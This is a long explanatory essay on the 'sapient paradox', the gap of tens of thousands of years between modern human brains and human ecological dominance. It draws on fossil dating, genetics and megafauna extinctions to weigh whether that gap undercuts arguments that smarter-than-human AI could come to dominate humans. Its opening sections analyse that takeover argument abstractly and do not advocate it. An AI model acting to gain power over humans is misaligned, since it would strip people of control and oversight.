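# The long delay between anatomically modern humans and human ecological dominance

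## What is the delay, and why does it matter to arguments about AI?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. For almost all of that time, all humans lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, cities and writing appeared several thousand years later, and industry is about 250 years old. People now have a power over other animals that no earlier species had. They can clear the animals' habitats, breed them for food or wipe them out.

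The delay is the time between the first people with roughly modern brains and human ecological dominance. Archaeologists have discussed a version of it since the 1990s as the "sapient paradox". Some people expect AI systems somewhat more intelligent than humans to become far more powerful than humans, and they cite human dominance over other animals as the precedent. The delay is an obvious objection to this argument, since the brains seem to have come long before the dominance.

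### The timeline

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (Richter et al., 2017) dates flint tools found with them to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000, by measuring how long ago fire had heated the flint. A tooth from one of the jaws, dated by another method, gave an age of 286,000 years. The oldest securely dated specimen until then was 195,000 years old, from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia, so the finds lengthened the known history of the species by about half. *The first of our kind* (Max Planck Society, 2017) describes the faces as almost indistinguishable from those of people today, but the braincases as having an older, elongated shape.

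*Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) has since described much older fossils from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, but places them before the first *Homo sapiens* and keeps Jebel Irhoud as the species' earliest site. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (2026) is more cautious, stating that fossils that "arguably" resemble the species appear between 300,000 and 243,000 years ago. Anatomically modern humans are people whose skeletons and skulls fall within, or close to, the range of people living today. The Jebel Irhoud people meet this definition only because it includes those close to that range.

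People left Africa several times, but most of the ancestry of today's non-Africans goes back to one departure. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* (2025) dates it to around 60,000 years ago, and *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) places it within the last 75,000 years. By 40,000 years ago, people lived in Asia, Europe and Australia.

About 70,000 years ago, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa pierced seashells for necklaces and scratched a pattern of crossing lines on a piece of ochre. Archaeologists use the term behavioural modernity for signs such as art, ornament, varied tools and long-distance exchange. The Blombos finds are evidence against an older standard view, summarised in *Expanding the causal menu*, that these behaviours all appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago.

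All this happened in the Pleistocene, an age of repeated glaciations that ended about 11,700 years ago. The period since, the Holocene, has been warm and stable. In *Becoming Human*, the Cambridge archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) dates the first settled villages in Western Asia to around 11,000 years ago, with crops and herds soon after. The round figure of 12,000 years comes from the early end of the estimates. Farming also began independently in China, Central America and West Africa. The first cities grew up in Mesopotamia not long after 4000 BC, and writing soon followed there and in Egypt.

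| Event | Years ago | Generations ago | Share of the species' history since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebel Irhoud fossils | 300,000 | 12,000 | 100% |
| Main departure from Africa | 60,000 | 2,400 | 20% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 480 | 4% |
| First cities | 6,000 | 240 | 2% |
| Industry | 250 | 10 | 0.08% |

This count assumes generations of 25 years, the figure that *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* adopts for both great apes and humans. *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* gives generations of about 32 years for men and 26 for women among living hunter-gatherers, which would lower the total to between 10,000 and 11,000. On either count, about 96 per cent of the generations passed before anyone farmed.

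The length of the delay depends on when one starts and stops counting. From Jebel Irhoud, the delay is 288,000 years to the first farms and nearly 300,000 to industry. Brain size was already within today's range at the time of Jebel Irhoud, but *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* dates the arrival of today's range of brain shape to between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Someone who thinks brain shape matters can count from then instead, which shortens the delay before farming to between 88,000 and 23,000 years.

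The end date of the delay also depends on how we measure ecological dominance, which is the power of one species to reshape ecosystems and decide the fate of others. The usual measures are range, extinctions caused, biomass and land use. Humans had spread from Africa to Australia by 40,000 years ago, so by range alone they were already doing remarkably well for a large mammal.

### The sapient paradox

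Renfrew raised his paradox in 1996 and set it out more fully in *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies* (2001). The paradox is that the human body and brain had taken their present form more than 40,000 years ago, yet the works that set people apart from other animals, such as pyramids, temples and cities, date from the past six or seven thousand years. He had told academic audiences that nothing very much of interest happened in the 30,000 years after *Homo sapiens* entered Europe. When specialists in the period objected, he acknowledged its stone blades, tools of bone and antler, beads, burials, flint from further afield, and the painted caves of France and Spain. But the caves occupy a small corner of the world, and he doubted that the rest would much interest a casual visitor from another planet. In an interview with the website Edge, he added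 that such a visitor, comparing these hunter-gatherers with their predecessors, would probably not have picked them out as "the clever bunch".

Genetics made the delay harder to explain. All living peoples have the same capacity for language, so Renfrew inferred that it existed before their ancestors left Africa and went separate ways. He concluded that a child born today has much the same innate abilities as one born 60,000 years ago, and that genetic change therefore cannot explain cities or writing. However, MIT Technology Review's *Our Past Within Us* (2008) reports that the anthropologist John Hawks and his colleagues found signs of recent selection on more than 1,800 human genes. They attribute the faster genetic change to the population growth that farming set off, so it is unlikely to have caused farming.

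Renfrew divided the human story into a "speciation phase", in which the species took its biological form, and a "tectonic phase", from the Greek word for carpenter, in which people remade their way of life through culture. In 2006 he began the tectonic phase with the departure from Africa. Renfrew (2013), in *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, dated its start to only 10,000 years ago and the genetic basis of humankind to 200,000 years ago, and asked, "So what took so long?" Finds at Jebel Irhoud have since added another 100,000 years to the gap, if the people who lived there count as fully human in mind.

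His answer was settled life. *Homo sapiens* was necessary for complex societies but not sufficient. The "hardware" had hardly changed, but the "software", by which he meant learned patterns of thought and behaviour, had changed a great deal. He gave more weight to settling in one place than to farming because people in Western Asia took many of the steps towards village life before they had domesticated anything. Some Native Americans of the north-west coast, who had abundant food without farming, also settled down and developed the kind of complex social order expected of farmers.

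The mechanism works through material possessions. A family that stays put builds a house, stores grain and keeps animals. People must then settle who may enter the house, who may take the grain and who gets the herd when its owner dies, and so a notion of property develops. People can also exchange what they own. Standard weights let them set the value of one good in terms of another, and eventually they begin to use money, with the first coins appearing in the Aegean in the sixth century BC.

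The philosopher John Searle calls money and property institutional facts, which hold only because people share an understanding that they do. Renfrew added that the object often comes before the idea. He argued that nobody could have formed the concept of weight without first holding heavy things and comparing them, and he thought that many such material symbols were generally absent among mobile hunter-gatherers.

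Renfrew's account explains what followed from settling better than why people took so long to settle. By 2006 he had also narrowed it, having decided that the chain from property to money fitted Western Asia and Europe but that China and Mesoamerica needed separate accounts.

In *The sapient paradox*, a review for the journal *Brain*, the psychologist Merlin Donald (2009) suggested two reasons there may be no paradox. The ice age climate may have ruled out farming until about 12,000 years ago, or there may have been no real delay, since people invented boats and navigation and took up painting and sculpture during the supposed delay. He still agreed with Renfrew's central point that cultural and technological change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago, and that there is no evidence of a major change in the brain that would explain it.

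Renfrew wanted to explain monuments, writing and money, so his paradox is not quite the right puzzle for the AI debate. Power over other species is different, because a band of hunters could in principle exterminate a large animal species without any notion of property.

### The argument from dominance and the objection from the delay

Returns to intelligence are the extra power or achievement that a given gain in cognitive ability brings. They are steep if a small gain brings a lot. Some people argue that human dominance shows steep returns, and that AI could repeat the pattern.

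1. Humans have overwhelming power over all other animals, including their closest relatives, the great apes.
2. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes. They are larger, but they have the same main parts in much the same arrangement.
3. The difference in cognitive ability that results explains the difference in power.
4. So a modest gain of this kind can bring an enormous gain in power.
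5. AI systems could come to exceed humans by a comparable margin.
6. So AI systems could come to hold the kind of power over humans that humans hold over apes.

The objection from the delay concerns the claim that cognitive ability explains the power.

1. People had essentially modern brains at least 60,000 years ago, and perhaps 300,000.
2. They gained overwhelming power over other species only with farming or industry.
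3. Nothing else held them back in the meantime.
4. If human intelligence brought great power by itself, people whom nothing else held back would have gained that power soon.
5. So human intelligence does not bring great power by itself.

If the objection succeeds, humans are more powerful than apes because of both their brains and something that came much later, so we can't infer the returns to intelligence directly from comparing the two.

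The argument from this delay against steep returns to intelligence depends on three claims about the past, and a defender of steep returns can dispute any of them. One is that human brains became modern early. If they kept changing in important ways until 35,000 years ago, then for much of the delay people did not yet have the intelligence whose returns are in question. Another is that humans gained power late, which is plainly true of cities and steam engines but much less clearly true of the ability to kill large animals or occupy new continents.

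Donald's point about climate casts doubt on the boldest claim, that nothing else held people back. The implications for AI depend on what the obstacle was. If it was climate, returns to intelligence may have been steep all along, and people had to wait for the ice to retreat. If there were too few people, or they lacked cumulative culture (knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent), then what was missing was itself a source of power. Anyone who predicts great power for AI would then have to show that AI systems would have it or could do without it.

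### Necessary, sufficient and fast

People on both sides of this dispute often conflate three questions: whether intelligence is necessary for power, whether it is sufficient, and how quickly it leads to power.

The delay gives no reason to doubt that intelligence is necessary for ecological dominance. Chimpanzees and gorillas also lived through the end of the last ice age, but neither began farming.

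The delay weakens the claim that the arrival of modern humans was sufficient for ecological dominance. Even if the modern brain is dated late, people lived for more than 20,000 years without farms, so Renfrew's conclusion that the species was necessary but not sufficient seems hard to avoid. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a cause that needs other conditions can still make all the difference once those conditions are in place. After the climate warmed, humans were the only apes that built cities.

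How soon intelligence brings benefits is a separate question from how large those benefits eventually become. They could be enormous and still take 10,000 generations to arrive. It is also not obvious that they were slow to arrive, because that depends on the timescale used for comparison. By evolutionary standards, the time between the early humans at Jebel Irhoud and the first cities was short. Hublin and colleagues cite genetic estimates that put the last common ancestor of living people and Neanderthals between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, so *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about two fifths to just over half of the time since that split. Donald points out that earlier ancestors needed hundreds of thousands of years to master fire and stone toolmaking.

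The 288,000-year delay is far longer than the years or decades that AI forecasts cover, but it can't be applied directly to AI. It could reflect slow thinking, slow population growth, slow learning from one generation to the next, or a long period of bad climate, and not all of these would slow down a machine.

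## Were human brains already modern 300,000 years ago?

Human brains had reached modern size by 300,000 years ago but not their modern shape, and it is unclear how much the shape matters. The objection from the delay assumes that people had essentially modern minds long before they had farms. Minds leave no fossils, so researchers use the insides of skulls, DNA and artifacts to estimate when modern minds appeared. Their estimates range from 300,000 to about 50,000 years ago.

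### The Jebel Irhoud skulls

Miners broke into the Jebel Irhoud cave in Morocco in 1960, and an almost complete skull was found there the next year. Its age remained unknown for decades. Researchers first thought it belonged to an African Neanderthal who lived about 40,000 years ago, and a later attempt to date a human tooth from the site gave an age of 160,000 years. That date was puzzling because a skull from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia was older and looked more modern. Some researchers concluded that the Jebel Irhoud people were a late-surviving archaic population.

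New excavations at Jebel Irhoud began in 2004 in sediment that earlier diggers had left in place. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues, 2017) describes a single layer that held the remains of at least five people: three adults, an adolescent and a child of about seven and a half.

The date of 315,000 years is the weighted average age of six burnt flint tools from the layer that held most of the bones. *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* gives ages for 14 burnt flints from the site, ranging from 240,000 to 378,000 years. The ages vary because the method depends on natural radioactivity in the sediment, which differs from spot to spot. The 95 per cent range for the layer is 383,000 to 247,000 years, and even at the young end the delay before farming would be 235,000 years.

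One skull was in pieces, so Hublin and colleagues reassembled its face in nine ways. Every version fell within the range of living people and was distinct from Neanderthals. But the interior shape of the long, low braincases fell outside today's range. The team concluded that the modern face appeared early in the history of the species and that evolution since then "primarily affected the braincase".

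### Size first, shape later

Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, studied that later evolution using digital endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the braincase, made from scans of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. They compared these with 89 present-day people (Archaeology, *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution*, 2018). The scans confirmed that brain size was already modern in the early fossils, and showed that brain shape changed gradually from long to round, reaching the present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

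Those two dates are less precise than they look. According to Archaeology, the oldest skulls in the sample date to 315,000 years ago, four date to between 120,000 and 115,000 years ago, and the rest date to between 36,000 and 8,000 years ago. The sample therefore has no skulls from the period of almost 80,000 years in which the shape became fully modern. The change was complete by 35,000 years ago, but it could have been complete much earlier.

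In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, Simon Neubauer, who led the study, points out that skulls from about 100,000 years ago found at Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel also lack the modern shape, although they are generally called anatomically modern. He would drop the term. By his standard, the Jebel Irhoud people belong to *Homo sapiens* but are not anatomically modern.

The change in brain shape is hard to relate to ability, because an endocast preserves the brain's size, outline and some impressions of its folds, but not its internal organisation. Two regions bulge in the rounder brain. The parietal lobes, towards the top and back, help to combine different kinds of information. The cerebellum, at the base, helps to control movement and also has a part in language and social understanding. Neubauer warns that the change in shape does not necessarily mean that these functions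 changed.

He infers that the shape is important from how babies' brains develop. Babies are born with rather long brains, which become round within a few months, at a critical time for the brain's wiring. A species that evolves rounder brains has therefore probably changed how its brains develop early in life. Some of his colleagues think a round brain may be merely the result of a large brain sitting behind a small face. But the Jebel Irhoud people had large brains and small faces, and their brains were still long. Others suggest that roundness is a side effect of walking upright. *The shape of the human language-ready brain* rejects this because Neanderthals walked in much the same way and did not have round brains.

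So early brain development probably changed within the species, but we can't tell from skulls whether the change made anyone cleverer. The skulls are compatible with the view that people at Jebel Irhoud lacked some important ability, but they provide little evidence for it.

### What living populations share

DNA offers a better way to date abilities, because researchers can observe the abilities of living people directly and use DNA to estimate when their ancestors separated. Renfrew used this reasoning to infer that the capacity for language is older than the main departure from Africa, since all living people share it. However, the deepest divisions among living people are within Africa and are considerably older than that departure.

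Mallick, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The Simons Genome Diversity Project*, sequenced 300 genomes from 142 populations and estimated when the populations separated. Because separation is gradual, they dated it to the point when half of the two populations' lineages trace back to the same ancestral population. They estimated that non-Africans separated from the KhoeSan of southern Africa 131,000 years ago, with a range from 173,000 to 82,000, and from the Mbuti of central Africa 112,000 years ago. The true mutation rate could be 30 per cent higher or lower than the rate they assumed, which would shift all these dates.

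Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, apply the same reasoning to the first division of the species, which they date to about 135,000 years ago. If the capacity for language had evolved after that, some living population would probably lack it, but none does. They infer that the capacity existed by then, though people may have begun to use it later.

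The conclusion depends on when human populations first divided, and more recent work puts that division much earlier. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced the DNA of 28 people who lived in South Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Most living southern Africans have some ancestors who arrived from elsewhere in recent millennia, which makes the older history harder to reconstruct, but the older individuals in this sample show no such mixture. Their ancestors had diverged from those of everyone else by about 310,000 to 240,000 years ago. By the same argument, these dates would make the capacity for language nearly as old as the Jebel Irhoud fossils. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, and that language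 therefore goes back about half a million years.

Gene flow weakens such arguments. Populations can keep exchanging genes after they begin to separate, so a capacity that evolved late in one could still have reached the others. Mallick and colleagues find that all the populations they compared shared a substantial part of their ancestry as recently as 100,000 years ago. Jakobsson and colleagues think it unlikely that eastern or western Africans passed many genes to southern Africans between roughly 150,000 and 1,300 years ago, but they think genes flowed the other way, perhaps as early as 70,000 years ago. If they are right, a new mental capacity that appeared 100,000 years ago would have had to start in the far south and spread north, or evolve more than once.

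Brain shape raises a similar problem. Living populations largely share the round braincase, as *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* notes, but their ancestors had begun to separate before the earliest fully round skull in Neubauer's sample. Perhaps the genes for a rounder brain spread between populations, or selection rounded the brain in several of them at once by acting on variants they all carried. Or the few long skulls that survive from around 100,000 years ago may have belonged to people with no living descendants.

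Mallick and colleagues also searched for a single late mutation that could have transformed the human mind. When a new mutation is very useful, its carriers leave more descendants until everyone has it. Everyone also inherits the stretch of DNA around it from the same recent ancestor. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. A sweep shortly before 50,000 years ago would have left a place in the genome where nearly all pairs of living people share an ancestor who lived less than 100,000 years ago. The team found no such place, and the highest proportion of pairs sharing an ancestor that recent was 68 per cent anywhere in the genome.

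They acknowledge that the search could have missed something, since it had imperfect statistical power and parts of the genome were unusable. It would also miss a change spread over hundreds of genes, in which existing variants each became slightly more or less common. They accept that such changes may have mattered, but argue that selection would then have been responding to new environments and ways of life, which would be the ultimate cause of the new behaviour.

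Claims that individual genes explain the modern human mind have held up poorly. One variant of the gene *TKTL1* increases the production of neurons in the frontal lobe. Neanderthals had the older version, while 99.97 per cent of modern humans were thought to have the new one. Jakobsson and colleagues report that the older version is common among living Khoe-San, at 32 per cent, and makes up 27 per cent of the copies in their seven best ancient genomes. They conclude that the new variant is unlikely to have been important for complex human thought. When they looked for protein changes found in all modern humans but not in Neanderthals, kidney function stood out.

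### Klein's late mutation

The idea of a single late mutation comes from the anthropologist Richard Klein. According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, he holds that favourable mutations affecting the brain's neurons caused modern behaviour to appear suddenly in Africa between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. If Klein is right, people 100,000 years ago had modern bodies but not modern minds, which would explain most of the delay. In 2000 the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued instead that modern behaviour built up gradually within Africa, in a process that had begun by about 200,000 to 150,000 years ago.

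The older African finds support McBrearty and Brooks. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* notes that people were mixing ochre into pigments by about 100,000 years ago, and that at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, they were hardening materials with fire at least 72,000 years ago. Hardening took several stages, so it required planning. Both practices began more than 20,000 years before Klein's date.

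The same work, however, describes a change of pace around 100,000 years ago rather than a smooth build-up. Through most of the archaeological record, hundreds of thousands of years passed between one new technique and the next. Then innovations began to accumulate. If that is right, there was a turning point, but it came about 50,000 years before the one Klein proposed.

More recent models describe modern behaviour as developing differently in different places. According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, Nicholas Conard proposes that it had several origins in different parts of the world. Manuel Will and his colleagues find that different parts of Africa followed different courses, none of them linear. The list of modern behaviours has also been questioned because, as *Theoretical and Methodological Approaches to Ecological Changes* points out,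 archaic humans did many of the things on it.

Inferring ability from behaviour is also risky. Although a pierced shell shows that somebody could make a necklace, people at a site without necklaces may have been able to make them too. Nobody farmed 20,000 years ago, but hardly anyone concludes that people then were incapable of learning how. Klein has to attribute the absence of art before 50,000 years ago to people's brains, but the absence of crops after that date to something else.

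A weaker version of Klein's idea is still possible. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx (2019), in *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins*, list 571 genes in which most people today carry a protein-changing variant that sets them apart from their extinct relatives. They think some of these variants affected neurons and brain growth. *Temporal mapping of derived high-frequency gene variants* estimated the ages of such variants and found clusters from different epochs, a pattern it describes as a mosaic. Together with the endocasts, this makes it likely that the brain kept evolving in small steps long after Jebel Irhoud. Some of those steps may well have come close to Klein's date, but little evidence now supports a single decisive mutation.

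### Selection in the past 10,000 years

Renfrew assumed that the innate abilities of a newborn child have hardly changed in 60,000 years. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and of 6,438 people from modern times.

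The researchers were looking for directional selection, in which natural selection pushes a gene variant steadily up or down in frequency. A variant can also become common because its carriers moved in, so the test first uses how closely each individual is related to every other to predict how common the variant should be at each time and place. The researchers then checked whether assuming a constant push in one direction improved the prediction. For 479 separate places in the genome, the probability of selection was above 99 per cent. Even so, directional selection accounts for only about 2 per cent of all the changes in frequency, and most of the rest comes from migration, mixture and chance.

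Traits such as height or performance in intelligence tests depend on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. For these, the team used polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants that a person carries:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₙgₙ

Here *g* is the number of copies of a variant that the person has (0, 1 or 2), and *β* is the estimated effect of each copy on the trait. The estimates come from studies that compare the DNA of many living people with their measured traits.

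The score that predicts results in intelligence tests rose by 0.74 ± 0.12 standard deviations over 10,000 years. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63 standard deviations. Reports of a rise of about one standard deviation in predicted intelligence are based on these figures. In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with the geneticist David Reich, a senior member of the team, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said a rise of that size would move the median person to the 85th percentile.

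That comparison applies only to the score, not to intelligence. Suppose the score explains 10 per cent of the variation in test results among people today. Its correlation with the results is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would therefore predict a rise of 0.74 × 0.32, or about 0.23 standard deviations, in the results, which is three or four IQ points. The full genetic change could be larger, because variants that the score leaves out may also have shifted.

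It is also unclear what the score measures. The variants' effects were estimated in people from industrial societies, where those who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer. Akbari and colleagues caution that test scores, income and years of schooling mean nothing in a society without writing, and that the variants behind them overlap heavily with variants that protect against obesity and diabetes. They found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume. Reich told Dwarkesh Patel that the trait under selection may have been something like a willingness to defer gratification. He said that in Iceland the score for schooling has fallen by about 0.1 standard deviations in the past century, and that the link with schooling disappears after adjusting for the age at which women have their first child.

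The trend itself is probably real. Ancient migrations within Europe could produce a false trend in a score built from European data. But the team again found a rise when it repeated the schooling analysis with effects estimated in East Asia, and migrations within Europe could hardly explain that result.

Comparisons between ancient peoples are harder to believe. Reich said that on a score built on modern schooling, the hunter-gatherers of Europe fall about three standard deviations below the modern average, while the early farmers who replaced many of them score about the same as people today. Taken literally, this would make the hunter-gatherers barely able to look after themselves. Patel objected by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who stresses how much a forager must know about food, shelter and fire. The score probably doesn't work for people whose ancestry and lives were so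 different from those of people today.

The timing of the rise matters more for the delay than its size. Reich puts the strongest selection on the score between 5,000 and 2,000 years ago, several thousand years after farming began and mostly after the first cities, so it can't have been a precondition for farming. It looks more like an effect of settled life, and so does the selection that Hawks and his colleagues reported earlier. The study also covers only one of the regions where farming began independently.

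### Where to start the count

The evidence supports three starting dates for the delay. The figures below use 12,000 years ago for the first farms, 250 years ago for industry and 25 years for a generation.

| Start (years ago) | Reason to start here | Years until farming | Years until industry | Generations until farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Brain size within today's range | 288,000 | 299,750 | 11,520 |
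| 135,000 to 100,000 | Capacity for language; innovations begin to build on one another | 123,000 to 88,000 | 134,750 to 99,750 | 4,920 to 3,520 |
| 70,000 to 50,000 | Main departure from Africa; Klein's late mutation | 58,000 to 38,000 | 69,750 to 49,750 | 2,320 to 1,520 |

The earliest date is right if brain size is what matters, and the oldest estimates of when the species first divided also support it. Anyone who thinks the rounder brain made people more capable will prefer a later date.

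The middle dates are the safest estimate of when the abilities that all living people share evolved. They allow for some evolution after Jebel Irhoud without requiring a major new capacity to spread among populations that had already begun to separate. The latest dates require either such a spread or a mutation that has left no visible trace.

Starting the delay later than 50,000 years ago is hard to justify. The range for brain shape ends at 35,000 years ago only because that is roughly the age of the first skulls after the gap in the sample. People had reached Australia by then, and Mallick and colleagues date the oldest divisions among non-Africans to around 50,000 years ago. It would have been very hard for a capacity that everyone shares to spread to all these populations after they had divided.

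If the human brain became modern as late as the evidence allows, the delay before farming was 38,000 years rather than 288,000. That is still more than three times as long as the period since farming began.

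## How much power did humans have before farming?

Before farming began, people had reached every continent except Antarctica and had probably exterminated many of the largest animal species on three of those continents. They lived on and used most of the land. But they numbered only a few million and together weighed far less than wild mammals did. The date the delay ended therefore depends on which of these facts counts as ecological dominance.

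### Range

The people who left Africa for good could live in more kinds of habitat than their ancestors. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) base this conclusion in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* on 479 layers from African archaeological sites, dated to between 120,000 and 14,000 years ago. They used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and leaf cover at each site when people lived there.

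They then fitted two statistical models to these layers and to random points elsewhere in Africa at the same dates. In the fixed-niche model, people always favour the same conditions, so their range changes only when the climate does. In the changing-niche model, their preferences can shift over time. Recent sites survive better than old ones, so the team thinned out the later layers until every period had a similar number. They repeated the analysis 100 times with different random selections, and the changing-niche model fitted clearly better in 91 runs.

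The changing-niche model shows people moving into the forests of west and central Africa and the dry lands of the north starting about 70,000 years ago. A second expansion, starting about 29,000 years ago, took them into every major African habitat. The fixed-niche model shows neither expansion, so a more favorable climate is unlikely to explain them.

The evidence for the forests is weak because only two of the layers come from tropical rainforest. Leaving out some of the later layers makes the periods comparable, but it can't make up for old sites that have decayed or that nobody has looked for. Hallett and colleagues also warn that a wider range of habitats may not mean a larger population.

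Their result may explain why earlier departures from Africa failed. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* cites evidence of *Homo sapiens* in Europe about 210,000 years ago, in south-western Asia about 177,000 years ago and in China between 100,000 and 80,000 years ago. These people left no detectable ancestry in anyone living outside Africa today. They probably travelled in wet periods, when rain made the Saharan and Arabian deserts passable. Andrea Manica, a Cambridge zoologist on Hallett's team, points out in the Max Planck Society's *Before dispersing out of Africa, humans learned to thrive in diverse habitats* that the route was harder between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago, yet the departure in that period succeeded.

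Like Klein's critics, Hallett and colleagues doubt that the cause was a sudden gain in mental ability. They also doubt that it was a single invention, because complex weapons are older than the expansion. Manica told Zimmer (2025), of the *New York Times*, that groups in Africa had come into closer contact and formed "a more connected species", though the study itself leaves the cause open.

Geographic range is a weak measure of dominance, because *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species with a smaller brain, had already spread to southern Asia and Europe. *Homo sapiens* stood out by reaching Australia, the far north and the Americas. People were hunting mammoths in northern Siberia 45,000 years ago and had entered North America by about 16,000 years ago.

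### The disappearance of the largest animals

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived within roughly the past 129,000 years. Only 11 survived: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, two wild cattle, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few species of small animals, plants or sea creatures died out in the same period.

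*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) lists 177 mammal species of 10 kilograms or more that disappeared from at least one continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table gives the paper's count for each continent and dates from Svenning and colleagues. The counts add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from several continents.

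| Continent | Species that disappeared | Main period of losses (years ago) | Earlier human species present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Spread over a long period | Yes |
| Asia | 38 | 60,000 to 5,000 | Yes, in most regions |
| Europe | 19 | 60,000 to 5,000 | Yes |
| Australasia | 26 | 60,000 to 40,000 | No |
| North America | 43 | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 | No |
| South America | 62 | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 | No |

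Losses of large mammals were worst where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 per cent of its large mammal species, while Uruguay lost 78 per cent. Sandom and colleagues compared 229 countries and similar regions, and found that the history of human settlement accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in losses, compared with 20 per cent for the best model using only climate. Adding climate to the settlement model improved it only slightly, and losses were linked to temperature change only in Eurasia.

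The model uses a crude measure of settlement that divides the world into sub-Saharan Africa, the parts of Eurasia where earlier humans had lived or hunted, and the places where *Homo sapiens* were the first humans. These groups largely follow the continents, so what looks like an effect of people may come from other differences between continents.

Hunters did not have to kill animals quickly to exterminate them. Large mammals breed slowly, so a small extra toll can push deaths above births. Suppose that deaths exceed births each year by a fraction *d* of the population. After *t* years, an initial population *N₀* has shrunk to:

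N(t) = N₀ × e^(−dt)

If a population of 10,000 animals shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year (*d* = 0.005), only one is left after about 1,840 years. The population falls by about 12 per cent in each 25-year human generation, which hunters might hardly notice. The geoscientist Paul Martin proposed that hunters wiped out species much faster in North America, but Svenning and colleagues reject this because people and many of the species that died out coexisted for thousands of years. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years.

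Surviving species provide another test of what killed off the mammoths, because a change in climate or the arrival of hunters that did so probably also reduced the populations of species that survived. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the population histories of 139 living species, using one genome from each. An animal inherits two copies of its genome, one from each parent. In a small population, two copies of the same stretch of DNA usually share a recent ancestor, so they have few differences. The pattern of differences along the genome therefore gives a rough history of population size.

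On average, the populations shrank by about 3 per cent between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89 per cent after that. The team fitted a model based on climate to the period before 100,000 years ago and used it to predict later populations. It worked well until about 75,000 years ago, then increasingly overestimated the number of animals. In the most accurate of 32 models, climate played no role and each species declined gradually after people arrived.

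This method also has limits. A population that splits into separate groups can appear to have changed in size, although so many species are unlikely to have split at about the same time. The climate data were global averages, and the time windows were too long to detect the effect of a short cold spell. The hunting explanation has the most trouble with American species, which began to decline before the earliest known human arrival. Bergman and colleagues suggest that the cooling climate hurt these species first, or that people arrived earlier than the known sites indicate.

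The case for climate as the cause of the large animals' decline is strongest in North America, where people arrived as the ice age was ending. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, found that the decline there tracked climate and not human population growth. They also criticise a common method of estimating past populations by adding up radiocarbon dates, because it confuses real rises and falls with dating errors. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used this method to link three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* argues that no single cause is likely to explain the losses worldwide.

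Stewart and colleagues' result weakens the idea that a human population boom killed off the animals. It is weaker evidence against slow attrition, because a human population of constant size can still kill more animals than are born.

Earlier ice ages make it harder to explain the extinctions mainly by climate. The climate had swung between cold and warm many times before, sometimes more severely, without selectively killing off the largest animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through all those swings. South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar climate changes at the end of the last ice age, but South America lost far more of its large mammals.

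Fungal spores preserved in lake mud give finer timing for the decline of large plant-eaters. The fungi grow on the animals' dung, so their spores become scarce when the animals do. Svenning and colleagues cite a site in Australia where the spores declined 41,000 years ago, when the climate was changing little. At several North American sites they declined between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. Saltré (2016) also rejects climate as the cause in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*.

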